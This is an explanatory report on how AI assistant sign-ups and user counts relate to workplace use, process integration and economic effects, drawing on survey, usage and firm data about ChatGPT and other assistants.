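# Whether Surges in AI Sign-ups Lead to Deep Economic Integration

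## What counts as use, adoption and integration

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks at a person's request. The best known, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022 and by a common estimate had 100 million users about two months later. AI assistants now have more than a billion users. Older technologies spread far more slowly. According to *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a review of adoption data by the research group Epoch AI, electricity took around four decades to go from zero to 70% of American households, and the telephone took closer to six.

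Businesses report much smaller changes. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries and found that 69% of the firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so their answers mostly reflect weaker models than today's. Companies were still making the same complaint in November 2026, when *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quoted a workplace consultant who hears from almost every company that individuals report gains but the organisation sees hardly any result.

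Weak technology does not explain this well. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Many of them work as AI agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a company's database instead of only answering messages. The gap between what available models can do and what people use them for is called capability overhang. Its size depends on how much of the uptake has turned into regular use, use at work, changed work processes and measurable economic effects.

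### The steps between an account and an economy

| Step | What has to happen | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | A person creates an account | Account totals |
| Repeated use | The person comes back | Active users per day, week or month |
| Use at work | The person uses AI for paid tasks | Worker surveys, usage records |
| Process integration | An organisation builds AI into the way it produces something | Surveys of business functions and workflows, company filings |
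| Firm output | The firm produces more, better or more cheaply | Sales per employee, costs, profit margins |
| Economy-wide effect | Enough firms change to move the totals | National statistics on output, employment and prices |

A sign-up is the creation of an account and doesn't show whether the person later used the service. An active user is a person or account that used a service at least once in a stated period, so the count depends heavily on the period chosen. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports survey figures showing that in November 2025 about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work at all, 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily that week. A headline could fairly use any of these figures. Usage records are an AI provider's logs of actual use. They avoid survey respondents' memory errors but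 cover only that provider's customers.

A large number of people at one step doesn't guarantee a large number at the next, because different people make the decisions. A clerk can sign up for an AI tool and keep using it without asking anyone, but only the employer can rebuild a process around it. Customers and competitors then determine whether the firm sells more or only charges less.

Organisations also do not always take the steps in order. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some workers used AI when their employers did not. Some firms also used AI when their workers did not, as might happen where a program screens payments for fraud without an employee typing a request.

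### Breadth and intensity

Breadth of adoption, which economists call the extensive margin, is how many people or firms use a technology at all, or how many tasks they use it for. Intensity of use, or the intensive margin, is how much each adopter uses it.

How widespread AI use appears depends heavily on what is counted. Allen reports that at the end of 2025, 18% of American firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The last figure is an employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. If an economy has one firm with 910 employees and nine with ten each, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms are adopters but the employment-weighted rate is 91%, even if only one department in that firm uses AI. Allen therefore treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share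 of workers with access to AI tools.

Survey estimates of AI use also depend on how the question is worded. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites research in which 7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services and 17% said they used it in any business function. Castellacci also criticizes studies for treating "adopting", "using", "implementing" and "innovating with" AI as interchangeable and rarely stating which one their data measure.

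The intensity of AI use can rise even when its breadth does not. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied usage records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations. (All five authors work for OpenAI or did the study as its paid contractors.) Between June 2025 and March 2026, the total text generated for customers grew about sevenfold. It grew nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025, so roughly half of the increase came from existing customers using it more.

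Neither the share of employees who use an AI assistant nor the time they spend on it shows whether work has changed. A firm's employees may all use an assistant for two hours a day and still do everything in the same order as before, with the same people responsible for it.

### Telling integration from mere use

Process integration means building AI into how an organisation produces something, in a way that changes how the process runs. A practical test is what would happen if the AI stopped working. A firm that has integrated AI would have to write a new procedure, move people between jobs or turn customers away, while a firm that only uses AI would follow the same procedure more slowly.

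The economist Avi Goldfarb makes much the same distinction in *The AI revolution may take longer than you think*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution. A "point solution" replaces a person with a machine for one task in an existing workflow, and from it a firm can normally expect at best "what you've always done, but a little bit better". A "system solution" makes new workflows possible.

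Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, turned this into a small mathematical model. Take a retailer with two employees. One decides what to recommend to a customer and the other decides what to stock. The firm's return R is

R = m(αA + γB) + (1 − m)βAB

Here A equals 1 if the recommendation suits the customer and 0 if it does not, and B equals 1 if the stock matches the recommendation. The firm earns α from the first success by itself, γ from the second by itself, and β, which is larger than α + γ, when both occur together. The number m, between 0 and 1, measures how modular the firm is, or how far one decision pays off regardless of the other.

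In a firm with m = 0, only the combination of the two employees' decisions earns anything. Without AI, the first employee always recommends the most popular item, which suits the customer with probability ρ, and the second always stocks it, so the expected return is ρβ. If the first employee gets an AI tool that perfectly predicts what each customer wants, every recommendation is right, but the second employee cannot see it and still stocks the popular item. The two decisions match only when the customer wants the popular item, so the expected return is still ρβ. Once the two employees also communicate, it rises to β, an increase of two-thirds if ρ is 0.6. A modular firm can gain from AI without changing how its employees coordinate. The model is deliberately simple, with two decisions and perfect predictions, but it shows how an AI tool can work as advertised without improving a firm's results.

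Economists place technologies of this sort in a wider category, general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, defined a general-purpose technology by three properties: many industries use it, it has inherent potential to keep improving, and its improvement makes users' own research and development more productive. Their examples are steam engines, electric motors and computers. The last property matters most here because much of the gain comes from what users invent around the technology, work that later writers call co-invention. Castellacci describes a case at the consultancy KPMG, which bought a standard AI assistant from the software company SAP. Competitors can buy the same assistant, but KPMG supplied it with records they do not have from its own past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation.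 Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day.

Choosing what goes into such an archive is an example of complementary investment, the spending on training, data, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it pays off. Because firms bear these costs before they see the benefits, measured productivity may stall or dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

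Researchers have begun to measure process integration directly. In November 2025 the Census Bureau started asking American firms about AI in 15 business functions. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that the bureau also asked about training, workflow adjustments and new technology investments. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score large American companies from 1 to 5, based on what they wrote about AI in their annual reports to the securities regulator. A company scores 1 if it mentions no AI use of its own, 2 if it is exploring AI, and 3 if it has AI in particular products or operations. To score 4, it must run AI at production level and expect a financial result. To score 5, it must make AI central to its strategy and use it throughout its business functions. In 2025, 11%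 of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4.

The law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports, which should limit exaggeration. But the score measures how a company describes AI's role in its business, and a company that sells AI can call it central without having changed how its own accounts department works.

Yu and colleagues use "deep integration" to describe a single firm. Deep economic integration means process integration across enough of the economy to measurably change output, employment or prices. The test is again whether removing AI, in this case from every business process, would shift national statistics by more than their ordinary noise.

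### A claims office, step by step

Suppose one of the forty clerks in an insurance company's claims office opens an account with an AI assistant out of curiosity. The provider's sign-up total rises by one, and the account still counts toward that total if the clerk never logs in again.

A year later, thirty of the forty clerks draft their letters to customers with the assistant, so breadth within the office is 75%. If each letter takes ten minutes instead of twenty, the clerks will report time savings, the share of work hours that workers say AI saves them. Whether the office settles more claims depends on pass-through, the fraction of saved time that becomes extra output rather than going into leisure, rework or waiting. If every file still waits four days for an assessor, the customer gets a better letter on the same day as before. This is use, because the clerks would go back to writing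 letters themselves if the assistant failed.

Then the company connects AI to its claims records. The system looks up the policy, checks the cover and fills in the file before a clerk opens it. The clerk now starts work at a later point, and process integration has started. Travelers, a large American insurer, has done something similar at the start of the claims process. Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026) describes an AI voice assistant that answers customers' calls, gives them information about their policies and takes them through to submitting a claim.

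Finally, the company redesigns claims handling and staffing. The German insurer Allianz did this in Australia for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how seven AI agents divide the work, which includes checking the customer's cover, confirming from weather data that there was a storm, looking for fraud and calculating the payment. A human then reads their summary and decides whether to pay. The agents finish in less than five minutes, and a claim that could take four days or more now takes a day or a few hours. These are the company's own figures for a simple product, but the process passes the test, since without the agents Allianz would have to put people back on each of those checks.

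Staffing has changed at the insurer Travelers, but the cause is less clear. In January 2026 its chief executive told investors that more than 20,000 staff used AI tools regularly, that the number of people in the claims call centres had fallen by a third, and that four centres would become two, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026). More than half of claims qualified for fully automatic processing, and customers chose it about two-thirds of the time, so roughly a third of all claims were processed this way. But the company had launched its voice assistant only the week before, too recently to explain the smaller call centres. Much of the change must come from automation that Travelers had built up over years. A firm that seems to have integrated AI quickly may have begun long before ChatGPT.

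The redesign of the imaginary office counts at the level of the firm if the insurer settles more claims per employee or spends less on each claim. One insurer is too small to affect economic statistics. Those would change only if insurers in general, and firms in many other industries, made comparable changes and the results reached wages, premiums or the number of jobs.

### Why the answer matters for sudden change

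Some forecasts include a sudden-impact scenario, in which AI's effect on the economy rises sharply within months or a few years. Governments would have little time to adjust taxes, benefits and training, and workers would have little time to change occupation. The likelihood of this scenario depends partly on how long firms need to complete the later steps towards integration. If each firm must reorganise at its own pace, surveys of workflows and training should show the preparations well before output or employment jumps. That warning could be short if AI agents come to need much less reorganisation. A record number of sign-ups is evidence about the first step only, so a forecaster who infers a sudden jump from it still has to explain how firms would complete the later steps so quickly.

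## What the record user counts measure

The estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months came from analysts at the investment bank UBS. Hu (2023) reported their note for Reuters at the beginning of February 2023, in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January, using data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic from outside. The figure was not a count of sign-ups and did not come from OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker. Similarweb estimated that about 13 million unique visitors a day came to the site that month, more than twice as many as in December.

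*ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives more detail from the note, which UBS had shared with AI Business. The analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 123 million unique visitors in January, 116% more than in December. That implies 57 million in December, the same figure that ITIF (2023), a technology-policy think tank, gives for ChatGPT's "users" by the end of that month. Wodecki's article first describes the 123 million as monthly active users and later as monthly unique visitors. The early user totals therefore appear to be website visitor counts from a single series.

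Visitors and users are not quite the same. In January 2023 people needed an account to use ChatGPT, and the site was often too busy to let them in. *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (Carr), Similarweb's post on the surge, mentions notices that the service was overloaded. Anyone who saw such a notice and gave up had visited the site without using the service. An estimate of monthly visitors also leaves out anyone who signed up in December and stayed away in January, so we can't calculate the number of accounts from it.

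Visits and visitors are easy to confuse too. Carr's headline gives 25 million daily visits, but the text below it gives 25 million daily visitors. The post's most precise figures are for 31 January, when 15.7 million unique visitors made 28 million visits, or about 1.8 each. Wodecki also cites Similarweb for 266 million "total users" since launch, which is too high if the other estimates are correct. Even if nobody came in both months, December's 57 million visitors and January's 123 million would add up to only 180 million. The 266 million is probably a count of visits.

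All these numbers are estimates. Similarweb says in its disclaimer that its data come from third parties and include extrapolations. The UBS figure is good evidence that an extraordinary number of people visited ChatGPT in its second month, but the total could be well off.

### One student, six counts

Suppose a student creates a ChatGPT account on Monday 9 January 2023, uses it twice that day on a laptop and once on Friday on a library computer, and never returns.

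| Measure | What it counts | What the student adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | Accounts that people have created | 1, permanently |
| Visits | Separate sessions on the site | 3 |
| Monthly unique visitors | Different visitors to the site in a month, as far as the tracker can tell them apart | 2 in January, if the tracker cannot link the two computers |
| Daily active users | People or accounts that used the service that day | 1 on Monday and 1 on Friday |
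| Weekly active users | People or accounts that used it that week | 1 for one week |
| Monthly active users | People or accounts that used it that month | 1 for January, 0 from February on |

A service's monthly user count is always at least as high as its weekly count, and companies choose which one to publish. OpenAI usually reports weekly users, while Google and Meta report monthly users.

At its first developer conference, on 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*). The UBS figure for January was also 100 million, but that was an outside estimate of monthly users, while the November figure was the company's own count of weekly users. Reaching 100 million users in a week is harder than reaching 100 million in a month, so ChatGPT had very probably grown in between, though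 we can't calculate by how much from these two figures.

### Daily users as a share of monthly users

Analysts often divide daily users by monthly users to see how habitually people use a product. In January 2023, ChatGPT had 13 million daily visitors and 123 million monthly visitors, a ratio of about 11%. Using the rounder figure of 100 million monthly visitors gives 13%. At those ratios, the average visitor came on three or four of the month's 31 days.

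Fast growth lowers the ratio of daily to monthly users, which helps explain why it was low for such a well-known product. Someone who first used ChatGPT on 30 January could appear in the daily counts on only two days that month, but counted in full toward the monthly total. According to Carr, traffic was growing by an average of 3.4% a day, so there were many such users.

The ratio for later years looks much higher, but it divides daily users by weekly users instead of monthly ones, and that alone can produce the difference. Epoch AI uses a figure of 160 million daily users for March 2025, and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million weekly users at the end of that month, which makes the ratio 32%. Because the divisors differ, this doesn't establish that people had become nearly three times as likely to use ChatGPT on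 any given day.

If 100 people use ChatGPT in a 30-day month, ten of them every day and the other ninety on one day each, spread evenly, then 13 people use it on an average day, the ten regulars and three others. Over a week, 31 people use it, the ten regulars and 21 others. Daily users are therefore 13% of monthly users but 42% of weekly users for the same pattern of use. A move from 13% to 32% could therefore happen with more frequent use, no change in frequency or even a slight decline. Messages per user, from OpenAI's own records, are a better guide to habit.

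### A surge that faded

Meta's social app Threads broke ChatGPT's record within six months and shows that a first surge can mean little. Meta launched Threads on 5 July 2023 to compete with Twitter, and five days later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed more than 100 million users. Because the app was less than a week old, that figure was in effect a count of sign-ups.

Gordon (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Threads is struggling to hold people's attention*, reported what Similarweb saw next. Between 7 and 14 July, daily users of the Android app fell from 49 million to 23.6 million. American users had been spending 21 minutes a day on it at the peak and were spending about six a week later. Twitter's users were still spending 25 minutes a day. (Dividing the 23.6 million by the 100 million sign-ups would exaggerate the collapse, because the sign-ups include iPhone users and the daily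 figure does not.)

Joining took very little effort because Meta built Threads on top of Instagram and people could sign in with their existing accounts. But Carr, whom Gordon also quotes, thought Threads still lacked a compelling reason for people to leave Twitter or start a new habit, and users complained of missing features such as hashtag search. Meta's executives were unworried, and Zuckerberg pointed out that tens of millions of people were coming back daily. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described an "initial peak and trough we see with every new product".

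If Mosseri is right, the months after the peak are a better test of a product than the peak. ChatGPT's decline was small. Fortune (2023) reported Similarweb's estimate that visits to the site fell by 9.7% in June 2023 and unique visitors by 5.7%. Threads, by contrast, lost about half its daily Android users in a week. But Threads recovered, and by 2025 Meta was reporting several hundred million monthly users, so neither its record first week nor its bad first month was a good guide to its later size.

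### From 100 million to more than a billion

Most of ChatGPT's growth came long after the record. In *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, Willison (2024) relays a company figure of 200 million weekly users in August 2024, 21 months after launch. Digital Watch reports that the count rose from 500 million in March 2025 to 800 million in October. ChatGPT therefore added more weekly users in about six months of 2025 than in its first 21 months. It had 900 million by late February 2026. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave the total as 1.2 billion.

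OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users earlier in 2026 but met stronger competition, according to American media reports cited by CTV News. When it announced "more than one billion active users", it did not say over what period. OpenAI later said that it meant weekly users and that ChatGPT had passed the mark in August, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

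A billion active users is much stronger evidence than a billion sign-ups would be, because an active user has to come back to stay in the count, but it doesn't mean a billion different people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic researchers, notes that people have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, so an active user may never have signed up. A footnote in the study about how users were counted caused an argument on social media in December 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that the researchers counted people who log in by their accounts and everyone else by cookies, small files that a website leaves in the browser. Someone with a work account and a private one therefore counts twice, as does someone who clears the cookies and returns without logging in.

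Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much logged-out visitors add to the count. They were a minority of users in the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, up to mid-2025, and Radar Digital found no evidence that OpenAI had inflated its numbers on purpose. It is also unclear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public totals. If it did so partway through, some of the growth comes from the change in method. Families that share one account lower the count, though probably by less than logged-out visitors raise it.

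In August 2026, Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) announced that its assistant had passed 1 billion monthly users. In October, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported the increase over the year. Because Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users, ChatGPT's lead is larger than the headline figures of 1 billion and 1.2 billion suggest. Adding the two figures together would also be wrong, because many people use both assistants.

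The News in Data compared company totals with estimates from Sensor Tower, a research firm that applies one method to every app. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, about a quarter below the 900 million that Google announced that month. It put ChatGPT at about 1.1 billion monthly users, only a little above the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February and the billion it reported in August. The monthly and weekly figures may be close because most monthly users also use ChatGPT in any given week, or because OpenAI's count includes duplicates that Sensor Tower's leaves out.

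Some of these users hardly chose to adopt AI. By the companies' own counts, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users 20 months after launch and Gemini took about 41, both faster than ChatGPT's 44 months to a billion weekly users. Meta puts its assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google puts Gemini on Android phones, so billions of people could open each assistant with one tap from the start. Someone who taps the assistant's button in a chat app once a month counts as a monthly active user, just like someone who plans a business with it.

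### Comparing AI with other apps

Hu's report set ChatGPT's two months against nine for TikTok and two and a half years for Instagram, and most later accounts repeat those numbers. The News in Data got a different ranking when it compared the products by time since launch, using OpenAI's weekly counts for ChatGPT and mostly monthly counts for the others. TikTok had more users than ChatGPT at the same age for about two and a half years, and ChatGPT overtook it only on the way to a billion, which TikTok reached in 49 months. This comparison puts ChatGPT at a disadvantage because weekly counts are stricter, and because TikTok's total includes the users of Musical.ly, an app that merged into it in 2018.

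Epoch AI looked for products that had reached 100 million users faster than ChatGPT and found two plausible ones, Threads and the phone game Pokémon Go. The Pokémon Go figure counts downloads, which are closer to sign-ups than to active users. So ChatGPT's early growth was exceptional, but other free apps have come close to it or beaten it, and none of them obviously changed how the economy works.

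### Comparing AI with electricity, computers and the internet

Economists usually compare generative AI with older and larger technologies, which requires choosing a start date for each. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming date each technology from its first mass-market product. In their nationally representative surveys, 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. Measured from those start dates, generative AI has spread faster at work than the personal computer did. Its overall adoption has outpaced both the personal computer and the internet by a wider margin.

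Other starting points are possible. Hobbyists were buying personal computers in the 1970s, before IBM released its first in 1981, and universities had linked their computers decades before most households heard of the internet. Epoch AI considers earlier starting points for AI too. Counting from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would add only about two years to the time AI took to reach 100 million users. Counting from the first language models would add decades, but Epoch AI rejects that because models before about 2020 were far less useful. Bick and colleagues' rule seems fair because it leaves out the laboratory years for every technology.

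Epoch AI compared ChatGPT with earlier technologies, from electricity to microwave ovens, using a chart of the share of American households that had each one. It measured how long each took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of households, and fitted lines to show how those times had changed. The time to 70% fell from about 40 years for technologies that appeared around 1900 to about 17 years for those that appeared in 2000. Extending the lines to 2022, when ChatGPT launched, gives eight years to reach 10%, ten and a half to reach 30% and 13 to reach 70%. ChatGPT had weekly users equal to 10% of the American population in just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

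The gap is so wide that moderate errors would not close it, but the comparison is rough. Epoch AI kept only technologies that eventually reached 70% adoption, which excluded anything that never caught on, as well as the internet, because the data stop in 2005. It estimated the number of American users from the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website, which overstates the number if Americans visit more often than other people. The data on older technologies also count households, while the ChatGPT data count individuals. That probably makes ChatGPT's adoption look slower than it was, because a household would count as soon as one member used it.

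Over the twentieth century, the later stages of adoption sped up, but the time to reach 10% of households did not shorten. A general speed-up in adoption therefore does not explain why ChatGPT reached its first 10% in about two years instead of the expected eight.

ChatGPT probably spread faster than older technologies because its users had already done the kind of spending that slowed those technologies down. This is also the main objection to the comparison. A family that wanted electricity in 1910 had to wait for a power line, pay an electrician and then buy things to plug in. A computer in the 1980s cost a large part of a month's wages or more. ChatGPT was a free website that people opened on phones and laptops they already owned, over connections they already paid for.

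Price also affects how strongly adoption indicates that someone intends to keep using a technology. A family that spent heavily on a computer expected to use it for years, while someone who opened ChatGPT in January 2023 may only have been curious. The same problem applies at work, where Bick and colleagues find that AI has a narrower lead over the personal computer. An office computer usually meant that an employer had decided to invest, whereas an employee can open an AI assistant in a browser without the employer knowing. The electrification of factories, which took decades, may be a closer parallel for the later steps towards integration.

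Despite this objection, the speed still matters, because cheap access also helps improvements reach people who already use AI. People had to buy a new machine to get a better computer, but a better AI model reaches existing users through the same app. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, moved to the newest model within two months. Apple's free iPhone update iOS 18 took about five months to reach 70% of eligible phones. Companies often limit free users to weaker models, so not everyone gets the best version at once. But a sudden improvement in AI could now spread without a billion people having to sign up first.

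## How often and for what people use AI assistants

Message counts are a better measure than user totals of how much people rely on ChatGPT, and *How People Use ChatGPT* gives the fullest public account of them. Chatterji and colleagues had exact daily message totals for OpenAI's consumer plans, then the free version and the Plus and Pro subscriptions. To find out what the messages were about, they randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each.

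A program removed personal details from the messages, and a language model then sorted them into categories without anyone reading them. The model used up to ten earlier messages as context, since a message like "10 more" makes sense only after a request for, say, things to do with teenagers. Among other things, it labeled whether each message was probably part of someone's job. Its instructions listed "rewrite this HR complaint" as work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as non-work. On a public set of chatbot conversations, the model's labels mostly matched those of human judges.

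The sample excluded people under 18, logged-out users, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages. People who handle confidential documents have more reason than most to opt out, so the sample may somewhat undercount use for work.

In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week. That is about 26 per user, or between three and four a day. One task can take several messages. Someone who asks for a letter and then requests four changes has sent five, so 26 messages might amount to only half a dozen conversations.

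### The average user and the typical user

Even 26 messages is more than most people send, because a few heavy users raise the average. If one person sends 170 messages in a week and nine others send ten each, the average is 26.

In early 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in *How will OpenAI compete?* that use of ChatGPT was "a mile wide but an inch deep". His main evidence was that 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, an average of under three a day, according to OpenAI's year-end promotion. He concluded that most users came a couple of times a week at most, and wrote that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who can't think of anything to do with it on an average day.

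The figure doesn't quite support that. A thousand messages a year is about 19 a week, and someone could send 900 by using ChatGPT briefly every day. People who joined in the autumn also had only a few months to send any. The figure does suggest that use is very uneven. The average weekly user in July 2025 was sending messages at a rate of more than 1,300 a year, well above what four-fifths of users sent over the whole year.

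### Work and everything else

Most of the messages have nothing to do with paid work. Chatterji and colleagues estimated the daily numbers for two Junes:

| Messages per day on consumer plans | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Not related to work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| All | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

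The number of work messages more than tripled, but their share of all messages fell by 20 percentage points. Users sent 716 million work messages a day, or roughly one for each of the about 700 million weekly users. Newcomers explain little of the fall in share, because people who had joined by mid-2024 also shifted towards personal use, and their non-work share closely tracked that of all users.

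OpenAI now publishes similar data regularly under the name Signals, and the October 2026 release covers a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analyzed all its files and found that the work share fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. Chatterji and colleagues found a lower share, 27%, for June 2025. The two series already differed by nearly five points in the summer of 2024, so the gap probably comes from how OpenAI drew the samples and doesn't show that work use has recovered.

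These data miss much of the most intensive work. As OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges, they leave out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so they probably understate business and technical use. Help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% of messages to 4.6% in the period Rijo examined. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that users are moving technical work from ChatGPT to Codex. A programmer who stops pasting code into ChatGPT and gives whole tasks to Codex is using AI more intensively, but lowers the share of work in the published figures.

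Practical advice, which includes tutoring, health questions and how-to instructions, is now the largest category, at 28.1% of messages. Writing led in mid-2024 with 34.1% but has dropped to 21.4%, while requests involving images and other media have risen from 2.0% to 8.8%. Companionship accounts for few messages despite the press attention it gets. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, compared with about 10% for tutoring or teaching.

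Surveys rank the uses of AI differently from message counts because they count people. In a poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 58% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information, 32% for writing and 30% for advice. Epoch AI attributes the difference to advice taking more follow-up questions. For example, someone planning a diet may send fifteen messages, while someone checking a train time sends one.

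Chatterji and colleagues distinguished "asking", where the user wants information or advice, from "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code. Doing made up 56% of work messages, and most of those were about writing. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Doing is the more obvious route to economic effects because its output can go straight into a work process. But Chatterji and colleagues argue that much of ChatGPT's value at work comes from asking, because better decisions matter a great deal in knowledge-intensive jobs. Asking was also growing faster than doing, and users seemed more satisfied with the answers.

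### Who pays, and what free users get

A subscription shows more commitment than a free account. The figures below come from press reports that Epoch AI collected and from OpenAI's later announcements.

| Date | Paying users or subscriptions | Weekly users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 million | 110 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 16 million | 350 million | 4.6% |
| April 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |
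| July 2025 | 35 million, consumer plans | 700 million | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | over 50 million, consumer plans | over 900 million | about 5.6% |
| December 2026 | over 100 million, consumer and business plans | 1.2 billion | about 8.3% |

Epoch AI put the April 2025 share at about 5%, although its totals give 4%. Either way, the share stayed near 5% for two years while the number of users grew eightfold.

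One in twelve weekly ChatGPT users now pays. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, notes that, unlike February's total, the new one includes business plans, and that OpenAI has not published the split. If 67 million of the 100 million subscriptions belong to individuals, the share of weekly users with individual subscriptions hasn't changed since February. Only a larger number would mean that individuals had become more willing to pay.

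Free users often get weaker models because the company pays for the computing power behind every answer, and stronger models generally use more of it. In 2025, Epoch AI found that free accounts mostly ran on models much weaker than the best available, or allowed only a few requests to the best ones. The difference has since narrowed for ordinary conversation. The Chinese technology writer 数码速览 (2026) reports in *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* that in August 2026 OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats, gave free users a newer default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and added a "Think" button for deeper reasoning.

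The larger difference between free and paying users is now in agents. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, an agent that runs on the stronger GPT-6 Astra model, for paying users only. It reached Plus subscribers in December. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a test by the journalist Casey Newton in which Dots turned down a radio interview that clashed with Newton's calendar. It also helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. A free user can ask ChatGPT how to fill in such a form, but then has to do the rest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a version for billions of people "someday".

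Many people who could use the stronger features of AI assistants don't use them. *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) reported that few users were choosing the more capable reasoning models before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reported that even on accounts that employers pay for, 14% of monthly users had never tried reasoning and 19% had never tried data analysis.

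### Heavy users on the same plan

That OpenAI report also compares people who pay for the same product. It measures how much reasoning the model does for each user by counting reasoning tokens, which the model writes to work through a question before answering. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Harder questions usually need more reasoning tokens.

OpenAI ranked Plus subscribers by this measure and compared the median user with the user at the 95th percentile. The heavier user consumed seven times as many reasoning tokens in total and almost three times as many per message. This suggests that heavy users send somewhat more than twice as many messages as the median subscriber and give the assistant harder problems. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber.

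The comparison covers only people who pay $20 a month, so it excludes the great majority of users and those on the more expensive Pro plan. The gap among all users is almost certainly wider.

The gap's economic importance is less clear. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* asserts that heavy users can produce more economically valuable work as a result, but a token count can't establish that. A model may reason at length about a chess puzzle and answer a question about an important contract in two lines. The country figures also show the measure's weakness. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, ahead of many much richer countries. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so only unusually keen users subscribe there. OpenAI earns more when people use its products more, which gives it a reason to describe light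 use as a problem.

### Evidence that use is deepening

There is good evidence that people use assistants more as they gain experience, so a snapshot of light use matters less. People sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024, and OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users that August. That is about 16 messages per user per week, compared with 26 a year later. The true starting figure was probably a little above 16, because there were probably fewer users in June than in August.

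Chatterji and colleagues also grouped users by when they had signed up, and found that messages per weekly user rose over time in every group. This average can rise just because light users leave, but the researchers also tracked the total number of messages from the earliest group. That total declined somewhat during 2023, started growing again in late 2024 and was higher than ever by mid-2025, so the users who stayed were sending enough extra messages to more than make up for those who had left. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth to better models and to people slowly discovering new uses for what the models could already do.

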